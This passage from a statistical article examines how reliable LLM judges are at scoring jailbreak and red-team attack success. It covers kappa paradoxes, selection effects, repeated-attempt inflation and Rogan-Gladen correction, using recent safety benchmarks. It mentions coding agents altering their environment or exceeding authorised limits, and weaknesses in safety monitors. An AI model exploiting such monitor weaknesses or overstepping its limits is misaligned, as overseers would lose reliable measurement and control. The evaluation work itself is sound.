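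The simulation also provides little evidence about very low success rates. The models' true rates ranged from 1% to 50%, and the judges' false-success rates could be anything from 0 to 100%. When Collot and colleagues tested rarer classes, they changed only the validation sample. At low rates, random variation in the number of false successes can matter more than how much the gap shrinks. The next table shows roughly how many attacks per model are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level.

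| True success rates of the two models | Example judge (*J* = 0.88) | Stricter judge (*J* = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 370 | 560 |
| 1% and 2% | 6,500 | 4,800 |

When successes are common, telling two models apart takes fewer attacks with the judge that has the higher *J*, as Collot and colleagues would expect. The stricter judge requires fewer when successes are rare, even though it misses 40% of them. The rankings that kappa and positive agreement gave at 1% prevalence are therefore right for comparing two well-defended models, although they seemed wrong for finding successful attacks.

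A high *J* doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate either. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses were true violations. Balanced accuracy was higher for a judge that flagged 19.6% of the responses than for one that flagged 11.6%. The first judge caught more violations, but its raw rate was much further from the true 8.3%. Collot and colleagues advise readers to look at the class-specific error rates as well. They also warn that balanced accuracy assumes a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model it assesses. A language-model judge that favours responses from its own model family would break that assumption.

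### Verdict flip rates

Some researchers compare a judge with itself instead of with another rater. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave language models a safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy, with three annotators required to agree unanimously that its meaning had not changed, and measured the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that changed.

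Language models can also change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the flip rate between identical runs, which they call jitter. Rewording added 1.1 percentage points to GPT-5.4-mini's jitter of 6.8%, and 7.6 points to Gemini 3 Flash's jitter of 1.1%. Rearranging the policy's sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini's verdicts beyond jitter, and moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol had no flips beyond jitter.

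Weng and colleagues prefer this measure to kappa for two reasons. If the share of "unsafe" verdicts is fixed, kappa is only a rescaled flip rate and adds no information. Kappa also includes the jitter, so a noisy judge can get a low kappa even if wording doesn't affect its verdicts. They left out Fleiss' kappa for the annotators who checked the rewordings, citing the kappa paradox, because those annotators had accepted 97% of them. They did report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 for whether the cases were clear or ambiguous, because that sample was evenly split.

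Subtracting jitter is an improvement, but a flip rate is one minus observed agreement, so neither measure can reveal a judge that always answers "safe" and therefore never flips. Weng and colleagues guard against this by also switching from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change verdicts. The switch changed between 32% and 71% of them, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe".

Rare successes would cause a further problem that Weng and colleagues' data did not have, since 65% of their cases were truly unsafe. They treat a flip rate of 5% as practically significant. If a judge called 1% of attacks successes under each wording of a policy, its flip rate could never exceed 2%, even if the two wordings produced no "success" verdict in common and the positive agreement between them was therefore 0.

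## What low values in red-team studies show

Several safety studies from 2026 report a kappa near zero alongside agreement of 80% or more. Most attribute the low kappa to Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradox and disregard it, but the votes behind these figures show several causes, some of which a reader would want to know about.

In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three language models judge whether an automated attacker has made another model get a task wrong. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five language models sort malicious prompts into requests for working code and requests for information, so their labels describe prompts, not the outcomes of attacks. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares three language-model judges with human annotators for a benchmark of coding agents. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan,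 2026), two people label responses to harmful requests.

The next table recomputes the figures under the three views. Its last two columns give the agreement on each label separately.

| Comparison | Rare label | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Rare label | Common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdversaBench*, Llama and GPT-OSS | attack failed | 86.7% | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.93 |
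| *AdversaBench*, GPT-OSS and Qwen | attack failed | 80.0% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.89 |
| *Code as a Weapon*, five judges on RedCode | asks for information | 85.0% | −0.08 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.92 |
| *SWE-Misbehavior*, Gemini and humans | environment changed | 92.5% | −0.01 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.96 |
| *SWE-Misbehavior*, Gemini and humans | resources wasted | 93.5% | −0.02 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.97 |
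| Bosco and Srinivasan, two people | incoherent text | 85.2% | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.82 | about 0.3 | 0.92 |

Krippendorff's alpha is within 0.03 of kappa in every row. Agreement looks good by AC1 in every row but almost absent by kappa. In the first five rows, no two raters gave the rare label to the same case, although they matched about nine in ten of each other's common labels.

As with Krippendorff's two doctors, these data contain no evidence that the judges can recognise the rare class. This does not mean the judges are bad, since the sample may contain too few rare cases, or the researchers may have removed the cases on which the judges would have agreed.

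### Keeping only the attacks that worked

*AdversaBench* starts from seed prompts that test reasoning, instruction-following and tool use. A program alters each prompt until the target model makes a mistake or the program reaches five attempts, and the three judges vote on every response. A "fail" vote means the target broke a written specification, so it counts as a successful attack. If the judges disagree, a fourth model decides.

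Khandelwal deliberately chose a weak target, and it eventually failed on every seed. The failures are task errors, such as writing more sentences than the prompt allowed, rather than harmful answers. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't show how often the model would comply with a harmful request, or how well these judges would recognise that compliance.

The paper gives the number of seeds as 45, but its agreement statistics fit 30. The judges cast one, three and three "pass" votes, which Khandelwal reports as 3%, 10% and 10%. These percentages are right for 30 cases, whereas for 45 they would be 2%, 7% and 7%. The agreement figures point the same way:

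| | Published | With 30 cases | With 45 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and GPT-OSS, agreement | 87% | 87% | 91% |
| Llama and GPT-OSS, kappa | −0.053 | −0.053 | −0.034 |
| GPT-OSS and Qwen, agreement | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS and Qwen, kappa | −0.111 | −0.111 | −0.071 |

The paper also reports that 90% of the reasoning seeds broke on the first attempt. That percentage is impossible with 15 seeds, but it would be nine out of ten in a smaller run. Khandelwal describes a pilot with 30 seeds, ten in each category, and the statistics probably come from it.

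The panel split on seven cases and cast seven "pass" votes, so each "pass" came from a judge outvoted by the other two. The way Khandelwal selected the cases made this likely, even though it looks bad for the judges. The program moves on to the next seed only after the panel confirms a failure, and only confirmed attempts enter the kappa calculation. When all three judges vote "pass", the program tries again, and their agreement isn't counted.

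The paper reports averages of 1.1 attempts per reasoning or tool-use seed and 2.4 per instruction-following seed, which makes 46 attempts for 30 seeds. The panel confirmed 30 of these attempts as failures, and the kappa calculation left out the other 16. In the best case, where all three judges voted "pass" on those 16, including them would raise kappa from −0.05 to 0.82 for Llama and GPT-OSS, and from −0.11 to 0.73 for GPT-OSS and Qwen. The paper does not report the votes, and some of the 16 may have been split votes that the fourth model settled as passes.

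With two raters, kappa is above zero only if the product of the two cells where they agree is larger than the product of the two cells where they disagree. If a dataset keeps only attacks that at least one rater called a success, the cell for attacks both raters called failures is empty. The first product is then zero, so kappa cannot be positive however good the raters are.

Suppose two annotators with the example judge's error rates label 1,000 attacks, half of which truly succeeded. They would both label about 405 attacks as successes and 485 as failures, and disagree on the other 110.

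| Cases kept | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Only the 515 that at least one annotator called a success | −0.12 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Neither annotator changed a label. Kappa falls by 0.90 because the rule removes every case that both annotators labeled a failed attack. Agreement on successes stays the same because it ignores those cases. Researchers can therefore make a class rare by how they select cases, and a low kappa computed after selecting cases by verdict is no evidence about the judges.

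The rule in *AdversaBench* is a little less strict. An attack that two judges passed could still enter the dataset if the third voted "fail" and the fourth model agreed, but this never happened.

It is also doubtful whether the judges should have agreed on any "pass", because the fourth model overruled all seven "pass" votes. In the one split vote that the paper prints, the task demanded exactly three sentences, the target wrote several paragraphs, and Qwen alone voted "pass". If the fourth model was right, every attack in the sample succeeded, and two judges who passed the same case would have shared a mistake. The judges would then have caught 97%, 90% and 90% of the successes, which is respectable, but nobody could calculate their specificity without any failed attacks. Khandelwal wrote the specifications alone and cautions that nobody else has validated them.

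Khandelwal recommends reporting how often the panel splits in each category and reading a kappa near zero as a sign of prevalence. Five of the seven splits were on instruction-following seeds, two were on tool use and none were on reasoning. The paper divides these counts by 15 seeds and gets 33%, 13% and 0%, but with ten seeds per category the rates would be 50%, 20% and 0%. The counts are useful because they show where the judges find the task hard, which neither kappa nor AC1 can do, but they cannot show whether the judges would recognise a failed attack.

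### One judge with a different standard

Young and Moody gathered 6,675 malicious prompts from eight published collections. Five judges each labelled every prompt "code" or "knowledge", and the majority label was final. In four of the collections, the majority chose "code" for at least 99% of prompts, and Fleiss' kappa was between −0.08 and −0.01. Young and Moody call kappa uninformative for these collections and recommend observed agreement instead.

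RedCode, a collection of 160 prompts for coding agents, has the lowest kappa. The judges were unanimous on 100 prompts and split four to one on the other 60. In a four-to-one split, six of the ten pairs of judges agree, so observed agreement is (100 × 1 + 60 × 0.6) / 160 = 0.85. The 60 dissenting labels are 7.5% of all 800, so expected agreement is 0.861 and kappa is −0.081.

If the judges had dissented at random, each with a 7.5% chance on each prompt, some prompts would have attracted two or more dissenters.

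| Judges who chose "knowledge" | Prompts observed | Prompts expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 108 |
| One | 60 | 44 |
| Two or more | 0 | 8 |

The last row would be empty by chance less than once in 2,000 times. The simplest explanation is that one judge cast most or all of the dissenting votes, because a judge votes only once on each item and so two of its dissents cannot fall on the same item. If so, that judge labelled up to 37.5% of RedCode "knowledge", while the other four labelled almost none of it that way.

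Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super is the most likely dissenter. It chose "code" for 60.6% of all prompts in the study, compared with 68.7% to 73.7% for the other judges. Its pairwise kappas with them ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, while theirs with each other ranged from 0.80 to 0.87. Dropping it raised the panel's overall kappa from 0.767 to 0.832. Young and Moody regard its dissent as useful information about borderline prompts. On RedCode, however, if a single judge applied a different definition of a request for code, its dissent would not show that the prompts are borderline.

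Their claim that kappa is uninformative on RedCode is only partly right. They describe kappa as numerically unstable when expected agreement approaches 1, but expected agreement here is only 0.861, and their 95% interval is narrow, from −0.099 to −0.064. The kappa of −0.081 is also informative because it is the lowest value that 60 dissenting labels could have produced, which shows that no two judges gave the same item a "knowledge" label.

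Every bootstrap resample of these prompts also contains only unanimous and four-to-one votes, so kappa is negative in all of them. The interval reflects uncertainty about how often the judges split, which could plausibly be on 30% to 45% of prompts. Although it is narrow, it is not a precise estimate of how well the judges can recognise a request for information.

Observed agreement is a weaker replacement than Young and Moody suggest. They note that it exceeds 0.80, which they call the conventional threshold for strong agreement, in all four lopsided collections. But on RedCode the observed agreement of 85.0% is slightly below the 86.1% expected by chance.

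As with the recordings of newborn seizures, raters can reach a high kappa even when one label is rare. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, compared two language-model judges on whether 1,794 responses from a DeepSeek model were refusals. The judges agreed on 99.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.951. Those figures imply that the rarer label made up roughly 8% of the total, about the same share as "knowledge" on RedCode.

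Young and Moody are right, though, that the RedCode value should not count against the panel. The same judges reached kappas of 0.66, 0.77 and 0.91 on three collections with many prompts of both kinds, so they can tell the two apart in those collections at least. RedCode may simply contain no requests for information. A perfect panel would then have labelled all 160 prompts "code", and kappa would have been undefined. Since no human labelled the prompts, we cannot tell from the study whether the 60 dissents were mistakes.

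### Too few violations to test a judge

The coding agents in *SWE-Misbehavior* did routine programming tasks without any attacker. Three annotators read the records of 200 runs and decided by majority whether the agent had read the right files, followed its instructions, left its environment alone and used resources reasonably. Three language-model judges answered the same questions. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average agreement with the annotators, and Do and colleagues used it to score the whole benchmark.

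The paper reports each judge's agreement and kappa but not the counts. For the two kinds of violation it calls sparse, only one set of counts fits all the published figures.

| Violation and judge | Found by humans | Caught by judge | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 0 | 14 | 92.5% | −0.01 | 0.92 |
| Environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0.98 |
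| Environment, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 51 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| Resources, Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 0 | 10 | 93.5% | −0.02 | 0.93 |
| Resources, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Resources, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 2 | 103 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Kappa fails to separate judges that differ greatly. On environment changes it is −0.01 for all three judges, although DeepSeek raised 51 false alarms and Claude raised three. AC1 does separate them, but it gives Claude 0.98 on both questions even though Claude caught none of the four violations. A program that never reported a violation would have scored slightly higher, at 0.995 and 0.985.

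It is still unclear whether these judges can recognise a violation. All three missed the only environment violation, but a judge that misses one case out of one could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 0% to about 97%. For the three resource violations that Gemini and Claude missed, the upper limit is 71%. Estimates can remain imprecise even with a few more rare cases. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, compared its judge with human raters on 73 cases, nine of them positive, and the bootstrap interval for kappa ran from 0.42 to 1.00.

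The false-alarm rates are much better measured, because nearly all the runs were free of these violations. DeepSeek wrongly reported an environment change in 26% of clean runs and wrongly reported wasted resources in 52%. This low specificity, rather than its kappa, shows that DeepSeek is a poor judge of these questions.

Gemini's false alarms matter more because the published rates are based on its verdicts. It flagged environment changes in 7% of the sample, while the humans found them in 0.5%, and none of its 14 flags matched a case the humans found. The same judge produced the benchmark's highest rate for this violation, 53% for one agent on tasks that involved running and testing code.

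Do and colleagues explain the values near zero mainly by prevalence. After reading the judges' reasoning, they add that most disagreements came from runs with very long records, in which a judge may lose track of what the agent did. Prevalence is a good explanation for the six rows above, but not for the results on whether the agent had read the right files, where the judges faced the same 200 runs and human labels.

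| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Rare human labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 23 or 24 of 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 0.08 | 0.82 | 2 of 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | −0.01 | 0.83 | 0 of 29 |

The last column again comes from the published agreement and kappa, which are consistent with each other only if the rarer human label occurred 29 times. Gemini matched most of these 29 labels, Claude matched two, and DeepSeek gave the label to only one run, incorrectly. Here a low kappa does identify bad judges, because 29 cases are enough to show the difference and Gemini did well on the same cases. AC1 scores DeepSeek slightly higher than Claude and makes both look sound.

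On instruction-following, Claude agreed with the annotators on 68.5% of runs and had a kappa of −0.12. Do and colleagues accept that the judges struggled with this question, and they do not list these violations among the sparse ones. If they had used the paradox to explain every low kappa in the table, they would have hidden a real weakness.

### A lopsided label that people also disagree about

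Bosco and Srinivasan study how a language model represents refusal internally, and test defences that strengthen it. An automated judge produced their attack success rates, so they had two people check a sample of 300 responses. The raters worked independently, without knowing which model or defence had produced each response. They recorded whether each response gave meaningful help with the harmful request, refused it and was coherent.

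| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the response comply? | 89.0% | 0.80 |
| Was it a refusal? | 90.3% | 0.82 |
| Was it coherent? | 85.2% | 0.24 |

With only two labels, kappa cannot exceed 0.78 at 89.0% agreement or 0.81 at 90.3%. The raters may have had a third option such as "unclear", or the paper may have calculated agreement and kappa on slightly different sets of responses. Either way, the values for compliance and refusal are high.

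If the two raters used "incoherent" about equally often, the published figures imply that it made up about 11% of their labels. That is not extremely rare, though Bosco and Srinivasan dismiss the 0.24 as uninformative because almost every response was coherent. The raters agreed on "incoherent" for about ten responses and disagreed on about 44, so when one called a text incoherent, the other did so only about a third of the time.

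Part of the low kappa comes from the lopsided labels. If the raters had disagreed about coherence as rarely as they did about compliance, on 11% of responses, kappa would have been about 0.44. The further fall to 0.24 comes from the additional disputes. Even with these label frequencies, kappa could have reached 0.80 if the raters had disagreed on about 12 responses instead of 44. They evidently had different ideas of what incoherent text is, which a reader could not tell from the AC1 of 0.82.

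The disagreement matters to the study because strengthening a model's tendency to refuse can break its output. For one rival defence, the automated judge put attack success at 100%, but only about one in ten responses passed an automatic coherence check. The rest were repetitive text that the judge counted as compliance.

Bosco and Srinivasan looked at 67 responses in the human sample that the judge had flagged as successful attacks. Both raters called four of them (6%) incoherent, and the paper concludes that the problem is small. The raters rarely agreed on this label, so 6% is better read as a minimum. Given the low kappa, it was sensible to use coherence only as a rough screen and not to report a rate for it.

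Bosco and Srinivasan also selected cases by verdict. They compared the automated judge only with labels on which both raters agreed, and left out 34 responses that the raters had not resolved. On the 97 remaining responses with a stored verdict, the judge matched the raters 94.8% of the time and kappa was 0.90. The omitted responses were presumably the hardest to judge, so the judge would probably have done worse on the full sample. In *AdversaBench*, by contrast, selection removed the cases on which the judges agreed and lowered kappa.

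### The same cases with a different threshold

Raters can also get a low kappa when they recognise much the same cases but apply different thresholds. The two judges in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* agreed very well on refusals, but their kappas for unsafe compliance were only 0.47 on responses from a Gemini model and 0.21 on responses from a DeepSeek model. The study therefore used refusal as its main outcome.

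The counts for the Gemini responses are as follows.

| | Second judge: unsafe | Second judge: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First judge: unsafe** | 147 | 5 | 152 |
| **First judge: not unsafe** | 266 | 1,958 | 2,224 |
| **Total** | 413 | 1,963 | 2,376 |

The second judge confirmed 147 of the first judge's 152 positives (97%) and labeled another 266 responses unsafe. Agreement on "unsafe" is 0.52 and AC1 is 0.86. Kappa is 0.47, close to the maximum possible with these totals. Even if the second judge had confirmed all 152 positives, kappa would have been only 0.49, because the second judge labeled so many more responses unsafe than the first.

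There is good evidence that both judges here recognise a core of unsafe responses, whereas the raters in *AdversaBench* and RedCode never gave the rare label to the same case. The two judges disagree about how much practical detail a response must contain to count as unsafe. A third judge disagreed with the first on 53 responses, and the second agreed with the third on 42 of them, which suggests that the first judge is unusually strict about calling a response unsafe.

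Neither kappa nor AC1 shows which judge finds more unsafe compliance, but the row and column totals do. The first judge puts the rate at 6.4% and the second at 17.4%. A difference between experimental conditions depended much less on the judge, at 11.5 percentage points with one and 9.9 with the other.

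## What judge errors do to a low attack success rate

The two judges in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* could both be wrong about the rate of unsafe compliance. A judge overstates the rate if it labels more failures as successes than successes as failures, and understates it if the reverse is true. Agreement coefficients cannot show whether a judge overstates or understates the rate, because they count both kinds of error as disagreement.

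### From error rates to a success rate

The expected ASR is the share *q* from the formula for kappa, made up of the true successes a judge catches and the failures it mislabels:

expected ASR = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

For the example judge at a true rate of 1%, the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288, or 2.88%. This is nearly three times the true rate, and about 69% of the attacks the judge labels successful actually failed. If no attack succeeded, the measured rate would still be 2%.

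Subtracting the prevalence gives the error:

error in the ASR = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) − (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's false positives and false negatives cancel at one true attack success rate. The judge overstates rates below that point and understates rates above it. The point is 16.7% for the example judge and 0.5% for the stricter judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.998.

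The next table adds an invented "cancelling" judge, whose false successes exactly equal its missed ones when 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed.

| Judge | True successes caught | False successes | Kappa | AC1 | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 90 | 198 | 0.46 | 0.978 | 2.88% |
| Stricter judge | 60 | 20 | 0.66 | 0.994 | 0.80% |
| Cancelling judge | 46 | 54 | 0.45 | 0.989 | 1.00% |
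| Always "failed" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0% |

The example judge and the cancelling judge have almost the same kappa, but only the cancelling judge reports the right rate. Its AC1 is almost the same as that of the program that never reports a success. The cancelling judge is right only by luck, since at a true rate of 0.1% it would report 0.59%.

A judge therefore needs higher specificity when the true attack success rate is lower. For false successes to add no more than a tenth of the true rate, the judge needs a specificity of about 99.9% when the true rate is 1%. It needs about 99.98% when the true rate is 0.2%, the rate Anthropic measured for single attempts against Claude Opus 5.

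Some judges in use fall far short of this standard. The panel of judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. If those error rates applied to a system that gave hazardous responses 1% of the time, the panel would flag about 38% of its responses. According to its documentation, the benchmark's absolute rates should not be read as precise estimates. The benchmark instead grades each system against a fixed reference, so that errors common to both partly cancel.

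A low reported attack success rate limits the number of false successes but not the number of missed ones. In Anthropic's coding tests, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 counted as successes, so at most 0.56% of attempts were false successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that missed every defect in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

### The same accuracy but different success rates

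Relative grading, like balanced accuracy, assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which those rates differ. Attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of each system's responses, but the expected ASR from its labels is 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

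The accuracy and the ASR together determine the error rates. At 50% prevalence, 80% accuracy means sensitivity minus the false-success rate is 0.60, and sensitivity plus the false-success rate is twice the ASR, or 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B. The next table applies these error rates to a true rate of 1%.

| System | Sensitivity | False-success rate | ASR at a true rate of 50% | ASR at a true rate of 1% |
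|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 46% | 16.6% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 60% | 30.6% |

At 1%, B looks almost twice as vulnerable as A, although at least 95% of the reported successes against either system are false. A validation study at 50% prevalence would not reveal this problem, because kappa, PABAK and AC1 are all 0.60 for both systems. The bias in a comparison depends on the difference between the two signed errors, here +10 and −4 points at the 50% rate, not on overall accuracy. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) traces this general rule to epidemiological work going back to 1954.

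Chouldechova and colleagues also collect evidence that real judges' errors differ between systems. Both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for compliance, but they rarely made this mistake with other models. In another study, measured success rates fell as the target's answers got longer, possibly because the judge's error rates changed with length.

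Attack methods can affect the judge too. Some attacks append strings of nonsense to the prompt, and a judge may count the confused answers they produce as successes. One judge flagged responses that contained only a marker for unknown text or for the end of the text.

In the clearest case, two judges ranked the same two models in opposite orders. The same attack had success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. If both judges were better than chance, used the same definition of success, and each had the same error rates on both models, their rankings would match, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

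Most of this evidence shows that error rates vary, but not by how much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four models. The annotators rated 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The researchers then tested other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. When the attack was to send the harmful request unaltered, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model's responses to 58% on another's.

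These judges would probably do better on a whole red-team run than the "coin flip" of the title suggests. The sample contains only responses that one judge had flagged, so it leaves out nearly all the flat refusals, which are easy to label. If 4% of failed attacks produced such difficult responses and a judge mislabelled half of them, its overall specificity could still be 0.98. The variation between models and attacks is better evidence, since the same selection rule applied to all of them. The study also found that judges could be nearly unanimous about a request and still consistently disagree with the annotators.

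### Repeated attempts

Many studies count an attack goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. Each failed attempt then gives the judge another chance to report a false success. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *K* failed attempts is

1 − specificity^*K*

| Specificity | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2% | 18% | 87% | 98% |
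| 0.998 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.9998 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 4% |

With 200 attempts per scenario, as in Anthropic's coding tests, the example judge would make about 39 of the 40 scenarios seem broken even if every attack failed. Anthropic reported 13 broken scenarios for Opus 5 with thinking. Even if all 13 were false, the error rate of Anthropic's judge was probably no more than about 0.2%, assuming its errors were independent.

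In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under both keyword matching and a Qwen3 judge. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under Qwen3. The researchers consider this a safety concern because a model that refuses once may comply later. But if the Qwen3 judge scored every response, a false-success rate of 0.7% per response could have produced the 50% with no true successes. They had no reference labels for the responses, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

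Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test with a different set of requests. They sampled 50 responses to each plain request at a high temperature, which makes outputs more random, and got an ASR of 83% on Llama 2. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that new jailbreaks should have to beat repeated sampling. That part of their argument assumes a perfect judge. With the example judge, 50 samples per request would give an ASR of 64% even for a model that never complied.

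False successes can also change the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, and Best-of-N fell from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and samples many responses. Multiplying by precision removes false successes but does not restore missed ones, so it would turn the example judge's 2.88% into 0.90%, not the true 1%. Precision also changes with prevalence, so researchers cannot reuse the precision from one test in another.

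In practice, judges make more errors on some requests than on others. In an audit in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), almost all the reported successes on the 20 hardest prompts were false. These false successes made up about 1.4% of the responses to those prompts. At that rate, 100 independent responses to one prompt would have about a 76% chance of including at least one false success.

Clustered errors can also inflate the attack success rate less than the formula predicts. Suppose the example judge still mislabelled 2% of all failures as successes, but all of these errors came from a tenth of the goals, where it mislabelled 20% of failures. After 100 attempts per goal, about 10% of goals would have at least one false success, instead of 87%. Researchers who know only a judge's average specificity therefore cannot tell how much repeated attempts will inflate the rate.

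### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a judge's error rates are known, the ASR formula can be solved for the prevalence. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 for disease screening:

estimated prevalence = (reported ASR + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's *J*. For the example judge's 2.88%, the estimate is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or exactly 1%. The next table shows the estimates for the same 2.88% with other error rates.

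| | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.90 | Sensitivity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specificity 0.97** | −0.16% | −0.14% | −0.12% |
| **Specificity 0.98** | 1.13% | 1.00% | 0.90% |
| **Specificity 0.99** | 2.38% | 2.11% | 1.90% |

An error of ten points in sensitivity changes the estimate only slightly, but an error of one point in specificity doubles it or makes it negative. Setting negative values to zero gives a possible rate, but that zero is not evidence that every attack failed.

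Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for language-model judges and give a confidence interval for it. When the judge has labelled a very large number of attacks, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[(1 − *p*)² × *Sp* × (1 − *Sp*) / *m*₀ + *p*² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) / *m*₁] / *J*²

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of true failures and true successes in the validation sample. If the sample had 500 failures and 50 successes, the example judge's corrected rate of 1% would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the judge's specificity.

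In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, with a specificity of 91 out of 94, or 0.968. The correction therefore sets every reported rate below 3.2% to zero. Three errors in 94 cases are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so the cut-off is very uncertain. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates were negative.

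*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their authorised limits, uses the correction more cautiously. A program verifies some violations, and a language model judges the remaining cases. The paper reports the verified violations and the uncorrected combined rate as its main results, and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis. This is sensible at low rates because it shows how much the answer depends on the error rates assumed for the judge.

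### Error rates from another system

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the validation sample has a different prevalence from the test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. But researchers might measure a specificity of 0.98 on one system and apply it to another where the true value is 0.97. If 1% of attacks on the second system succeed, the judge would report 3.87% and the correction would give 2.1%.

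Borrowed error rates can even reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared how accurately two models answered biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

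The failure would usually be milder in a good red-team study, because these were exam answers and the judge was much worse than the example judge. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. But a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions the two models were almost equal and the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind.

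A judge's error rates can differ between systems even if it treats any given task the same way for each system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a new agent version that solves tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise, which lowers the judge's overall sensitivity for that version. In red-teaming, a defence that blocks the obvious successes and leaves only partial, ambiguous ones could have the same effect. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes correcting a rate only where the validation data cover the target system and the judge is informative, and otherwise reporting a range of possible rates. The protocol is still untested on real agents with live judges.

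### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. In its simplest form, researchers label a random sample of the attacks by hand and subtract the human success rate from the judge's rate on that sample. They then subtract this gap from the judge's rate on all the attacks. For example, if humans find 10 successes in a sample of 1,000 attacks and the judge reports 29, the gap is 1.9 percentage points. A judge's rate of 2.88% on all the attacks is then corrected to 0.98%.

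The judge's error rates can differ between systems, because the method uses labels from the system under test. The labelled sample must be representative, however. On a balanced sample, where humans found that 50% of attacks succeeded, the example judge would report 46%. Adding that four-point difference to 2.88% would give 6.88%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected rate.

A later version, PPI++, also chooses how much weight to give the judge:

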